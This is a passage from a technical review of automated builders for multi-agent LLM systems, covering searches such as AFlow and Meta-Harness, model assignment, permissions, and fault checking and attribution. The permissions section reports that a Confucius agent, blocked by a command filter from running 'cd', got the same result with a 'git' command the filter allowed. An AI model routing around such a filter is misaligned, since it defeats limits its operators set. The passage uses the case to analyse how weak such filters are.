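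The archive keeps mediocre designs as well as good ones. In a run on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, Hu and colleagues traced the best design back to three earlier ones. Round 5 introduced varied feedback on draft answers, round 11 added experts that judged particular traits such as simplicity, and round 12 simulated human feedback. None of these scored especially well at first, and a search that kept only its current best design would have discarded them.

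In 2024, Hu and colleagues ran 30 rounds of search per subject, with GPT-3.5 in the finished systems. On DROP, a reading test, the best discovered system scored 79.4 out of 100, against 65.8 for the best hand-made design. On multilingual school mathematics, it scored 53.4% against 39.0%. The gains on general knowledge (69.6% against 65.9%) and graduate-level science (34.6% against 31.6%) were small enough to be due to chance. They also tested a method that improves only prompts, which scored 69.1 on DROP and 30.6% on the mathematics, good evidence that changing the structure helped on those two tests.

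These results are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 made many mistakes that a second look could correct. Later tests were much less favourable. When Zhang, Xiang and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search with GPT-4o-mini in the finished systems, its designs averaged 67.2 over six benchmarks, while a single direct call to GPT-4o-mini averaged 72.8. They were testing a rival to their own method, but a search that does worse than no search has a serious problem. They blame the archive, a single growing list that forces the designer to extract useful lessons from an ever longer prompt.

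### AFlow's tree search

AFlow instead organises past designs as a tree. Each node is a complete workflow, and each child differs from its parent by one change, such as an added operator or a reworded prompt.

Before the search, AFlow runs a blank workflow five times on the validation questions and keeps the questions whose scores vary most, because those the model always or never gets right would not help distinguish between designs. Each round of the search then has four steps.

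First, AFlow picks a workflow to build on, from among the best so far and the blank one. The probability of picking workflow $i$ is

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{\exp(\alpha (s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\alpha (s_j - s_{\max}))}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates, $s_i$ is the workflow's score, $s_{\max}$ is the best score, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The first term gives every candidate an equal share, and the second favours high scores. Suppose two workflows score 80 and 78 percent and the blank one scores 70. AFlow then picks them with probabilities of about 61%, 31% and 8%. Without the first term, the blank workflow's chance would be about 1%, and the search would almost never start afresh.

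Next, a language model changes the chosen workflow. Its prompt includes the changes already tried on this workflow, whether each one helped or failed, and a log of wrong answers. AFlow then runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores. It records the change and its effect with the original workflow, so that later attempts to change that workflow can avoid known failures. The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop rising.

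On GSM8K, round 5 added a reviewer that rewrote answers without any reasoning of its own, and accuracy fell. Round 14 had a model rephrase each problem, which put too much emphasis on discounts. Both failures stayed in the record while the search continued from better branches.

With GPT-4o-mini doing the tasks, AFlow's designs averaged 80.3 over the six benchmarks, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-made method, which takes a vote over five answers. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues report this 4.3-point difference as a 5.7% improvement, which is a relative figure. On HotpotQA, AFlow scored 73.5 and the best hand-made method scored 69.2.

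The designs depend partly on the model that ran them during the search. When GPT-4o-mini ran both workflows on a coding task, the one AFlow had found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8%, and the one it had found with GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7%. This is a problem for MAS², whose generator plans a system without knowing which models will run it.

A search also costs money before the system answers any real questions. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports about $44 for one 20-round AFlow search, which is easier to justify for a workflow that will answer thousands of questions than for one that will answer ten. The method is still in use, and *FlowScout* (2026) applies the same kind of tree search to workflows with tools. If an agent called the wrong tool during a run, the next change might add a tool-calling step. If the tool received invalid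 arguments, the next change might revise the prompt that produces them.

### MAS-ZERO: redesigning for each question

AFlow and Meta Agent Search need validation questions with known answers, which many users don't have. In *MAS-ZERO* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one agent designs and redesigns a system for each question without such a validation set.

The agent first answers the question with each of four standard methods: step-by-step reasoning, a vote over several answers, a debate, and repeated self-correction. It then breaks the question into sub-tasks, assigns one or more of these methods to each, and writes the resulting system as code. Once the syntax and data fields have been checked, the system runs and produces another candidate answer.

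The agent then reviews the intermediate outputs to check whether each sub-task was solvable and whether the sub-tasks together cover everything the question needs. The working agents can also flag a sub-task as too hard. For the opera house question, a first plan might find both architects but only Utzon's birthplace, so the next plan would add a sub-task to find Gehry's. If "where was the Guggenheim's architect born?" proved too hard as one step, the agent could split it into finding the architect's name and finding his birthplace.

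After five such rounds there are nine candidate answers. The agent ranks them by how often they occur, removes invalid ones and picks one.

With GPT-4o in every role, MAS-ZERO averaged 35.81% on three hard benchmarks, against 28.37% for AFlow and 23.26% for plain step-by-step reasoning. The average weights each benchmark by its size, and more than two-thirds of the lead over AFlow comes from SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, where MAS-ZERO scored 25.83% and AFlow 16.25%. The agent did not pick its own final answer on SWE-Bench because, according to Ke and colleagues, the compiler directly determines whether a solution is correct. If this means that the benchmark's own tests were used to choose among several attempts, MAS-ZERO had an advantage that AFlow lacked. On the science questions, where the agent did choose, MAS-ZERO led AFlow by 3.6 points.

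The review questions seem useful. When Ke and colleagues replaced them with a general request for criticism, the average fell by 5.1 points.

The MAS-ZERO paper also reports that the system's science score approaches 95% when a perfect judge picks the final answer, and takes this as a sign of how much the system could gain from better checking. But the questions are multiple choice with four options, so nine independent random guesses would include the right answer about 92% of the time. The result therefore provides very little evidence about the quality of the designs.

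### What the searches of 2026 added

In 2024, designer agents saw little of a past design beyond its code, its score and perhaps some wrong answers. Hu and colleagues suggested that year that a designer should read the full logs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) builds a search around this idea. It looks for the best scaffold for a fixed model, where the scaffold is one Python file that controls the prompts, the memory and what the model retrieves. The designer is a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, that can open the code, scores and complete run records of every earlier attempt. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. The search sets no rules about which design the agent should build on. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds.

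Lee and colleagues tested how much the records matter by withholding them from the designer. The task was text classification, such as predicting the criminal charge from a description of a case. When the designer had only code and scores, its median scaffold reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding summaries of the runs barely changed this (34.9%), while the full records raised it to 50.0%. This finding is useful because summarizing the records is an obvious way to save money, and here the summaries left out most of what the designer needed.

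In the final test on new examples, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6%, 7.7 points above the best hand-made one, and used less than a quarter as much text per question. Most of the gain came from the criminal-charge data, and the scaffold scored slightly lower on a chemistry dataset. It also led by 2.9 points on nine datasets not used in the search, so its advantage extended beyond the original three.

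Lee and colleagues' other two results are weaker. On olympiad mathematics, a scaffold that retrieves similar solved problems raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, but this was only 1.3 points more than ordinary keyword retrieval achieved. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, the discovered scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-made scaffold the search started from. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so this small gain may not carry over to new tasks.

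Other teams have since used the method. *HERO* (2026) uses it as a baseline with GPT-5 as the designer, and keeps the initial scaffold if no candidate beats it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) replaces the outside designer with one 8-billion-parameter model trained both to edit the scaffold and to solve the tasks. It reports comparable accuracy on the text-classification task.

*AutoDesign* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar search to a practical job, turning a scientific paper into a conference poster. It divides the scaffold into five components: context and memory, tools, the runtime, process control, and feedback. Each round may change only one component, so that any gain or loss can be traced to it. A change is kept only if it raises the score on the training papers and doesn't lower it on a second set of papers, whose results the designer never sees.

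Luo and colleagues then added the finished scaffold to seven combinations of model and coding agent. The average score on ten papers rose from 54.99 to 67.39 out of 100. The weakest combination gained 19.6 points and the second strongest only 5.0, so scaffolding again seems to help weaker models most. Ten papers are a small sample, but Claude Code also scored higher with the scaffold on a set of 100 papers, at 78.32 compared with 70.01 without it.

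In *AgentFactory*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) widened the search to include models. Their designer picks a model, chooses data and settings for fine-tuning it (further training for a particular use), and writes the workflow code. It stops when the system meets targets for accuracy, cost and speed, or after 20 rounds. On a Chinese finance exam, four rounds of workflow changes raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.7%, and fine-tuning on financial data then raised it to 72.5%. Later the designer found that many questions involved calculation and added mathematical training data, which raised accuracy to 74.6%. Once accuracy had passed the 75% target, the designer reduced the cost from $1.14 to $0.60.

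AgentFactory averaged 68.9 across eight benchmarks with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 59.8 for AFlow. Nearly all of this lead probably comes from fine-tuning. AgentFactory's full version beat its workflow-only version by 8.2%, and if that means percentage points, the workflow-only version did about as well as AFlow. The fine-tuning data also included the benchmarks' own training sets. The comparison shows that fine-tuning is worth adding where possible, especially in specialised subjects, but it doesn't show that AgentFactory designs better workflows.

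### How designs go wrong

Generators tend to add more agents than a task needs. MetaAgent's first drafts often failed because they had too many states, and long texts passed through steps that contributed nothing. Zhang, Liu and Xiao therefore have a language model compare every pair of states and merge those whose agents have similar roles, until no such pairs remain. Without merging, the score on a creative-writing test fell from 0.86 to 0.65, below the 0.76 scored by a single direct call to the same model.

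The simplest test for needless complexity is to compare a design with a single call. Another is to remove one agent at a time and see whether the score changes. MetaAgent's merging rule compares only the agents' roles. This takes less compute but is riskier, because it could merge a writer with a checker whose job sounds similar but is useful because it is separate.

A stronger model can also make complexity unnecessary. The best ARC design for GPT-3.5 used an elaborate feedback system. When Hu and colleagues ran their top designs on the stronger Claude Sonnet, that design scored 38.7%, while one with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision scored 48.3%.

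A designer that reads its own past work may also produce near-copies of it. The two self-reviews in Meta Agent Search are meant to prevent this, but the same model writes the proposal and judges whether it is new. Two of the three best mathematics systems it found are named "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop" and "Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop", and they scored 50.2% and 47.4%. Similar names don't prove that the programs are similar, and an old design may have a new name. Getting the same questions right and wrong is a better sign that two designs are similar. After early experiments, Ke and colleagues forbade the designer in MAS-ZERO from inventing new kinds of agent, partly because its inventions closely resembled existing ones. It can therefore only rearrange and adjust its four methods, which prevents copies but also rules out new components.

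The third common failure is committing too early to a weak plan. Luo and colleagues warn that their designer "may converge prematurely" on a scaffold that is only satisfactory. In the search they illustrate, the score rose, levelled off, and rose again only after a person suggested a different direction. The sign of this failure is several rounds in a row where every change is small, every new design descends from the same parent, and the score barely moves.

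A search that has found the best available design looks much like one that is stuck. AFlow stops when its top scores no longer rise, so it can't distinguish the two, although its occasional restarts from a blank workflow make an early dead end less likely. AutoDesign keeps only one active scaffold and has no such restarts, which may be why it needed outside help. The generator in MAS² is the most exposed to this problem, since it writes a single plan for each question and has no alternative to compare it with.

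## Making the design run: the implementer's work

A blueprint for the opera house system names a planner, a searcher, a reader and an answerer, but it can't run yet. The implementer still has to give each agent a model and working instructions, and connect the search engine and document browser. The agents also need budgets, such as a limit on searches or spending, and permissions. The reader, for example, must be able to open web pages but doesn't need to delete files. The last step is a trial run on a question with a known answer.

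Builders divide these steps very differently. In MAS², the implementer only chooses the models. In *Confucius Code Agent*, Wong, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a builder that does much more, and they used it to develop an agent that fixes problems in large codebases.

| Step | MAS² | Confucius |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the models | the implementer | the developers |
| Write the instructions | the generator | the builder |
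| Connect the tools | people wrote the operators in advance | the builder attaches existing tools and can write new wrappers for them |
| Set limits | the generator's code caps the search rounds; overspending starts the corrector | the user states limits on a form |
| First test | none before the user's own question | the builder runs a set of test tasks |

### Choosing from a catalogue

The implementer that Wang and colleagues trained receives the user's question as well as the blueprint, so it can assign different models to the same blueprint's agents for different questions. Four agents and five models allow $5^4 = 625$ assignments, and the implementer picks one without trying any of them. It relies on its training, which gave successful systems a higher reward if they cost less.

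The catalogue in the implementer's prompt has short descriptions of the models but no prices or test scores. The entry for GPT-4o, for instance, mentions "exceptional performance in complex reasoning". The implementer therefore has to learn about costs mainly from training, and for a model added later it has little more than the description.

Descriptions alone can be a poor guide to choosing models. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, asked a strong language model to recommend models for a two-agent system that answers HotpotQA questions. One agent plans, and the other searches and solves. The recommended pairs averaged 34.1% accuracy. A random search, which tried about a quarter of the 81 possible pairs and kept the best, averaged 72.3%. The comparison was uneven, because the random search used about 4,200 trial answers and the language model only 200.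 The MAS² implementer also had training that the recommending model lacked, though only on the models it practised with.

Some of the implementer's choices may also have no effect, because it can't change the code around them. In one program that Wang and colleagues print, the generator set up three code-writing agents, but the loop calls the first one three times. If the implementer gave each agent a different model to get more varied attempts, two of the models would never run.

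### Models the implementer had not trained with

To get the newer-model MATH scores mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues added Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the original list of models, two at a time.

| System | MATH | Cost | Bamboogle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 69.7% | $0.54 | 32.8% | $0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 68.0% | $14.48 | 83.2% | $2.27 |
| GPT-5-Mini alone | 87.3% | $1.22 | 80.8% | $0.21 |
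| MAS², original models | 71.3% | $0.74 | 67.2% | $0.15 |
| MAS² with Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5-Mini | 88.6% | $2.22 | 82.5% | $0.53 |
| MAS² with Qwen3-Coder and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | $15.47 | 84.2% | $2.57 |
| MAS² with GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.6% | $16.14 | 84.0% | $2.73 |

On MATH, the natural comparison is GPT-5-Mini alone, since anyone with access to it could skip MAS² altogether. For the cheaper and the dearer pairing that include GPT-5-Mini, the price of each added point in dollars is

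$$\frac{2.22 - 1.22}{88.6 - 87.3} \approx 0.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{16.14 - 1.22}{90.6 - 87.3} \approx 4.52$$

The price rises more steeply than the second figure suggests. Moving from the cheaper pairing to the more expensive one adds two points and costs $13.92 more, or $6.96 per point.

The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 15.1% from unseen models. That figure matches the gap between Qwen3-Coder alone (69.7%) and MAS² with Qwen3-Coder and Gemini (84.8%). GPT-5-Mini alone beats that version of MAS² by 2.5 points for less than a twelfth of the cost. Gemini's score alone (68.0%) also looks suspiciously low for such a strong model. If the scoring program failed to read some of its answers, for example, a team could gain many points by having another agent rewrite them.

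The implementer seems to handle new model names sensibly. In one MATH design printed in the paper, Qwen3-Coder writes the programs, GPT-5-Mini has three of the other four roles, and the older GPT-4o-mini does one of the two opening analyses. But Wang and colleagues did not run the same blueprints with GPT-5-Mini in every role. If that version also scored 88.6%, the implementer's choices of model would have added nothing to the accuracy.

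### A strong model in the wrong role

Using the best affordable model in every role can fail badly. Hua and colleagues tested all 81 planner–solver pairs of nine models on HotpotQA. The best pair scored 74.3%, with the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the nine models, as solver. Opus in both roles scored 31.7%, because as planner it often answered from memory without calling the solver, which had the search tools. All nine pairs with Opus as planner ranked in the bottom eleven.

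This is partly a fault in the instructions. A prompt that forbade the planner to answer, or code that always called the solver, might have fixed it, so the result doesn't prove that Opus plans badly. But an implementer that can change only the model names would have to choose a different model as the planner.

Good pairs can also be cheap. Qwen3 Next 80B as planner with gpt-oss-120b as solver scored 71.8% for $0.13, while the best pair cost $2.64.

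The right assignment also depends on the task. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested every planner–executor pair of four models in five domains. They compared each mixed team with a baseline of equal cost that divides the tasks between two single-model teams, one for each model. On software repair, the mixed team scored 44 points above this baseline when GPT-5.4 planned and MiniMax-M2.7 executed, but 8.1 points below it when the roles were reversed. The 44-point gain was the largest of 60 such comparisons. On questions about financial documents, mixing models made almost no difference because all four were about equally good.

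Jiang and colleagues also found that the executor typically costs about six times as much as the planner, because it has to keep rereading the tools' output. A cheaper executor therefore usually saves far more than a cheaper planner.

If neither descriptions nor a model's general strength predict the best assignment, someone has to test whole systems, and the number of candidates multiplies with every role. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method that makes this testing cheaper. The method uses the fact that assignments that are expensive to use are also expensive to test. It alternates between searching for better answers and searching for lower costs, and uses each result for both. On eight benchmarks with up to 1,681 assignments, it found most of the best trade-offs (assignments that no other beats on both quality and cost) for about 30% of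 the cost of testing every assignment.

As with AFlow's search, that price makes sense only for a design that people will reuse, so MAS² has to trust its implementer's guess.

### Fitting prompts and models together

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) presents UniMASO, a method that chooses prompts and models together. It proposes a change to one agent and scores the effect on that agent's output, the next agent's output and the final answer. It keeps the options that offer better quality or lower cost.

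UniMASO averaged 70.40 across five benchmarks. When Cai and colleagues tuned the prompts first and assigned the models afterwards, the average fell to 66.39 and the cost doubled. A single untuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent scored slightly higher than this prompts-first version, at 66.68, for half the cost. MAS² may have the same weakness, because it also fixes its prompts before choosing models. The four-point gap needs to be replicated, though, because changing the number of past attempts available to UniMASO moved its average by as much as 3.3 points.

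Cai and colleagues instead emphasise that their mixed team slightly outscored the best team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for every agent (70.40 against 69.79) and cost 85.2% less. But a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with a tuned prompt scored 68.25 for almost the same cost as the mixed team, and did better on coding. So most of the saving was available without a team, and using the mixed team added about two points to the score.

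UniMASO tended to give larger models to agents that reason or check and smaller ones to agents that summarise. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports a similar result for a search system. A team with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 3-billion-parameter search and answer agents performed almost as well as a team of three 7-billion-parameter models, and cost 41.8% less. Those agents were trained for their roles, so small models without that training might do worse.

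Using too cheap a model for one agent can spoil the work of the others. *AgentRouter* (2026) describes how a cheap model may produce a subtly wrong result that a stronger model then has to reason from. In the opera house system, a weak reader might confuse the Guggenheim in Bilbao with the one in New York, whose architect was born in the United States. Even an excellent answerer would then compare the wrong countries. It would still answer "no", so a first test that checked only the final answer would miss the fault.

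### Confucius: from a form to a tested agent

A developer who uses the Confucius builder starts by describing the agent they want in plain language, for example one that sorts through failures in a company's automated software tests. The builder turns this description into a form that covers which code the agent may work on, what limits on speed or safety apply, which existing tools to attach, and which tasks to use as tests. After the developer confirms the form, the builder writes the agent's prompts and configuration and connects its tools and memory.

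Then the builder starts the new agent and gives it the test tasks. It checks the agent's outputs, logs and tool calls for problems, such as formatting edits incorrectly or recovering poorly from a compiler error. It changes the prompts or tool settings, or writes a new wrapper for a tool, and runs the tests again until the agent meets its targets. The user confirms the specification before all of this, so the confirmation does not cover the prompts and settings that the builder later produces.

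Much of the benefit seems to come from how the builder presents tools to the agent. Wong and colleagues found that working tools often gave poor results because their prompts and error messages didn't suit realistic tasks. Their file editor, for example, needs an exact copy of the text the agent wants to replace. The builder rewrote the error message for inexact copies. It now includes the closest match, the differences, an explanation of the required format, and an instruction to keep using the editor rather than create a new file or switch to command-line tools.

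With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 44% of 100 software tasks with simple tools and 51% with the tools the builder had refined. This is decent evidence that tool setup matters, although the gap is only seven tasks. It doesn't show that refining the tools requires an automated builder, because Wong and colleagues did not compare them with tools a person had tuned with similar care.

MAS² has a small example of a tool with a wrong description. The generator's prompt describes the operator ScEnsemble as generating several candidate answers and selecting the best. In the programs printed in the paper, ScEnsemble receives a list of finished answers and only selects one. A generator that relied on the description might leave out the agents that write the candidates. Training can teach a generator the real behaviour, but correcting the description would be simpler and would also help any new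 builder.

### Permissions and budgets

Permissions determine which files, tools and commands each agent can use. The formal blueprint in MAS² lists the tools but doesn't record which agent may use each one, and the implementer's prompt has no place to add that information. Unless the surrounding software sets narrower limits, an agent may have more access than its task needs. The opera house answerer, for instance, could do its job with no tools.

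A builder can write such a limit into the agent's prompt, but the limit then works only if the model obeys it. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent teams, enforces limits in software instead. Each agent runs in its own container, a sealed-off environment with only the files and tools it needs. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit or run code. The executor can edit and run code but gets only a brief from the planner. The verifier reads the requirements and the executor's results and decides whether the work passes. The drawback is that the executor can't see anything the planner leaves out of the brief.

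Filtering individual commands is less reliable. In a run published by Wong and colleagues, the Confucius agent tried to enter a folder with `cd` and check the state of the code there. The filter rejected the command because it began with `cd`, so the agent got the same information with a single `git` command that the filter allowed. This was harmless, but the agent could also write and run Python scripts, which can change folders or start other programs. An implementer can therefore learn little from the filter alone about what the agent can reach, because that depends on the agent's environment.

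Budgets need similar care. Confucius caps the number of times an agent can repeat its loop, which prevents endless runs but could also cut off a long task just before it succeeds. A spending limit also affects the choice of models, so the builder needs to know it early. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives an example with several budgets per 1,000 runs. At $50, the program that assigns the models could afford Gemini 3 Pro for most tasks. Doubling the budget to $100 changed only one assignment, moving technical diagnosis up to Claude Opus 4.5.

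## Finding and repairing faults: the corrector's work

A corrector has to decide when to step in, where the fault lies and what to change. In MAS², a short rule settles the timing. At each step $t$ of the run, the corrector starts if

$$\text{spending}_t > \text{budget} \quad \text{or} \quad \text{outcome}_t = \text{failure}$$

Only the run's resource use or an explicit failure can start the corrector. Resource use is the total consumed so far, for example in tokens or steps. Explicit failures include a search engine that stops working or code that crashes.

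### What the trigger misses

Suppose the reader in the opera house system misreads a page and reports that Jørn Utzon was born in Canada. The answerer compares Canada with Canada and wrongly replies "yes". The program has finished within its budget and no tool has failed, so the corrector never starts and the user receives the wrong answer.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that runs with wrong results often finish without an explicit error. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which agents worked one after another. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

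The rule is still useful with weak models. *MASLab* (2025) sorted the failures of AgentVerse, an early agent system, running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On the MATH benchmark, 57% of the failures were runs that produced no final answer because some output had the wrong format. On the GPQA science questions, the share was only about a fifth. A program can easily detect a missing answer. But stronger models probably make fewer formatting mistakes, so the trigger would miss a larger share of their failures.

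The budget condition has problems too. Consumption only increases and the rule has no reset, so a run that has passed its budget is still over it after a repair. The corrector is also prompted to find the root cause of an error in a log, but if a hard question needed a long search, the log may contain no error.

### A catalogue of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with expert annotators to study 150 run records from agent teams and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. The annotators' labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks.

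| Group | Some of its failure modes | A possible case in the opera house system | Does the MAS² corrector start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | disobeying the task or role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | The planner keeps sending the same query | Only if spending passes the budget |
| Misalignment between agents | withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, drifting off the task | The reader finds Frank Gehry's birthplace but leaves it out of its message | No |
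| Verification | stopping too early, checking wrongly or not at all | The planner accepts a page about the wrong Guggenheim | No |

Faulty checking is closely associated with failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini-3-Flash, 66% of the failed runs contained an incorrect verification, compared with 14% of the successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some of this gap follows by definition, since a system that has a checker and still delivers a wrong answer has usually checked something wrongly.

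The groups of failure modes are more reliable than any count of how often each mode occurs. Cemri and colleagues studied models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old, and *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of individual modes because they changed between drafts. The catalogue also assumes the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failure modes that arise only when agents keep private information or act for different people. Most target systems run as one program for one user, so the original groups fit them well.

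### Contracts and checks in Meta-Agent

Checking what each agent returns could catch many failures that never cause a crash. Xu and Tai built Meta-Agent, which they released in May 2026, around such checks.

When Meta-Agent's planner divides a task, it writes a contract for every agent. The contract lists the fields the agent receives and returns, assertions about its behaviour, and things it must not do. For example, in a team for competition mathematics, the agent that classifies problems must return exactly one subject area and must not give an answer. A contract for the opera house reader could require a birthplace, a country and the sentence that supports them. A checker could then compare the country "Canada" with a supporting sentence that names Copenhagen.

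Meta-Agent tests each agent in two ways before the run. A program checks that the code is well formed, has the required functions and starts without errors. Then a language model simulates the agent on sample inputs and judges whether its outputs would meet the contract. The reliability of the second test depends on how accurately the model predicts what the agent would do.

An agent can go through up to three rounds of testing and rewriting, and even that may not be enough. In one example in the paper, the mathematics classifier's prompt included instructions to solve the problems. The verifier rejected it, then rejected the second version because of how it defined its search tool, and rejected the third because the instructions to solve problems were still there. This took eight minutes. The example shows, as Xu and Tai say, that the verifier can detect a confused role, but it also shows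 that rewriting can fail to fix a simple fault. A working classifier nevertheless appears in the sample run that follows, and the paper doesn't explain how it got there after three rejections.

During the run, a checker compares each output with the contract before the next agent receives it. If an output fails, Meta-Agent sorts the fault into one of three kinds:

| Fault | What has happened | Repair | Opera house example |
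|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The agent had correct inputs and made a mistake | Retry the agent with the checker's feedback | The page gives Copenhagen and the reader returns Canada |
| Upstream | An earlier agent supplied something wrong | Rerun the earlier agent, then the one that failed | The planner asked about the Guggenheim in New York |
| Structural | The division of the task is wrong | Rebuild the affected part of the team | The reader's contract has room for only one architect |

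The same mistake can be a different kind of fault depending on which agent caused it. In Xu and Tai's example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold, but the agent that writes the code uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If the agent that analysed the specification never mentioned the strict inequality, the fault is upstream and the analyst runs again. If the analyst did mention it, the fault is local and only the code writer has to retry. Sorting faults this way keeps most repairs small, because the system rebuilds part of the team only when no existing agent could solve the problem.

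Contracts between agents can't guarantee that the whole system works. One reader agent might return the country where Utzon was born and another the country where Gehry lived, and both outputs would satisfy a contract that specifies "country". *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that accidents can come from interactions between parts that each work as designed, so checking the parts can't replace checking the whole.

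### Meta-Agent's results

Xu and Tai compared Meta-Agent with AFlow, the tree-search designer, and with simpler methods, all using GPT-4o-mini:

| Benchmark | One model, step-by-step prompt | AFlow | Meta-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 78.5 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 88.6 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 67.9 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| MBPP (coding) | 71.8 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
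| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.8 | 56.2 | 69.6 |
| Average | 74.7 | 80.3 | 82.7 |

Meta-Agent's lead of 2.4 points comes almost entirely from MATH. Over the other five benchmarks, it averages 85.3, compared with 85.1 for AFlow. On HotpotQA, Meta-Agent scores four points below AFlow and less than two points above a single model.

The comparison is also weaker than it looks. Xu and Tai ran their own system once per benchmark, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance. They copied all the other methods' scores from the 2024 AFlow paper instead of rerunning those methods. Small changes in how a program extracts and scores answers can change scores on MATH a lot, and the largest gain is on that benchmark.

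The best evidence for checking is the ablation on DROP, in which removing verification lowered the score by 7.1 points to 75.6, nearly three points below a single model with a step-by-step prompt. But the ablation removed only parts of the construction phase. Xu and Tai did not separately measure the checks during the run or test how often Meta-Agent classifies faults correctly.

They also replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout, which raised the average to 87.9. They take this as a sign that the method works with any model, but without a score for Sonnet 4.6 alone, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the team.

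### How much a checker can add

A small calculation shows why checks between agents can matter so much. Suppose that six agents work in a row, that each is right 95% of the time, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The team succeeds with probability

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.735$$

Now add a checker that catches 80% of errors and allows one retry. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the checker catches it and the retry is right:

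$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.988, \qquad 0.988^6 \approx 0.930$$

Checkers also reject good work. If this one rejects 10% of correct outputs, the calculation becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + (0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.80) \times 0.95 \approx 0.983$$

and the team succeeds about 90% of the time. The bracket is the chance that a step needs a retry. It comes to 0.135, so the team makes 13.5% more agent calls, and the checker's own six calls come on top of that.

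More generally, let $p$ be the chance that an agent is right, $c$ the share of errors the checker catches and $f$ the share of correct outputs it rejects. The checker then adds

$$p(1-p)(c-f)$$

to the success rate of each step. It helps only if $c$ is larger than $f$. A checker that rejects outputs at random adds cost and no accuracy, however strict it is. The gain also shrinks as agents improve. With agents that are right 99% of the time, the same imperfect checker raises the team's success rate from 94.1% to 98.2%, a gain of about 4 points instead of 17, and still causes 10.7% more agent calls.

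False rejections are easy to cause. In the example of the function that looks for close numbers, Xu and Tai mention sorting the list as a method the planner should not have picked. A checker that followed their example would reject correct work, because sorting the list and comparing neighbours gives the right answer and is faster than comparing every pair.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the team accepts every retry unchecked. The first assumption is more doubtful, because a model that has misread a page may well misread it again. But Meta-Agent's retries include the checker's feedback, which could make them more accurate than first attempts.

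### How well models locate faults

When a run fails, the corrector has to find out which agent caused the failure and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made this a separate research problem. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, they blame the earliest.

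The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. CaptainAgent, an automatic builder, produced all but one of these systems, so the data is close to what a corrector in a builder team would face. Three experts took about 84 hours to label the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the faults. It identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs when it read the whole log at once. It was best at finding the exact step when it read the log one step at a time, but was right in only 14.2% of runs. On the short logs from the automatically built systems, GPT-4o found the step less often when it read the whole log at once than random guessing would have (about 13% against 19%). On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all the methods fell to nearly zero.

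Later studies report better results:

| Study and setting | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, best method for each | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The same study, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same study, full records and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, short logs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
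| The same study, long logs | 57–82% | 25–39% |

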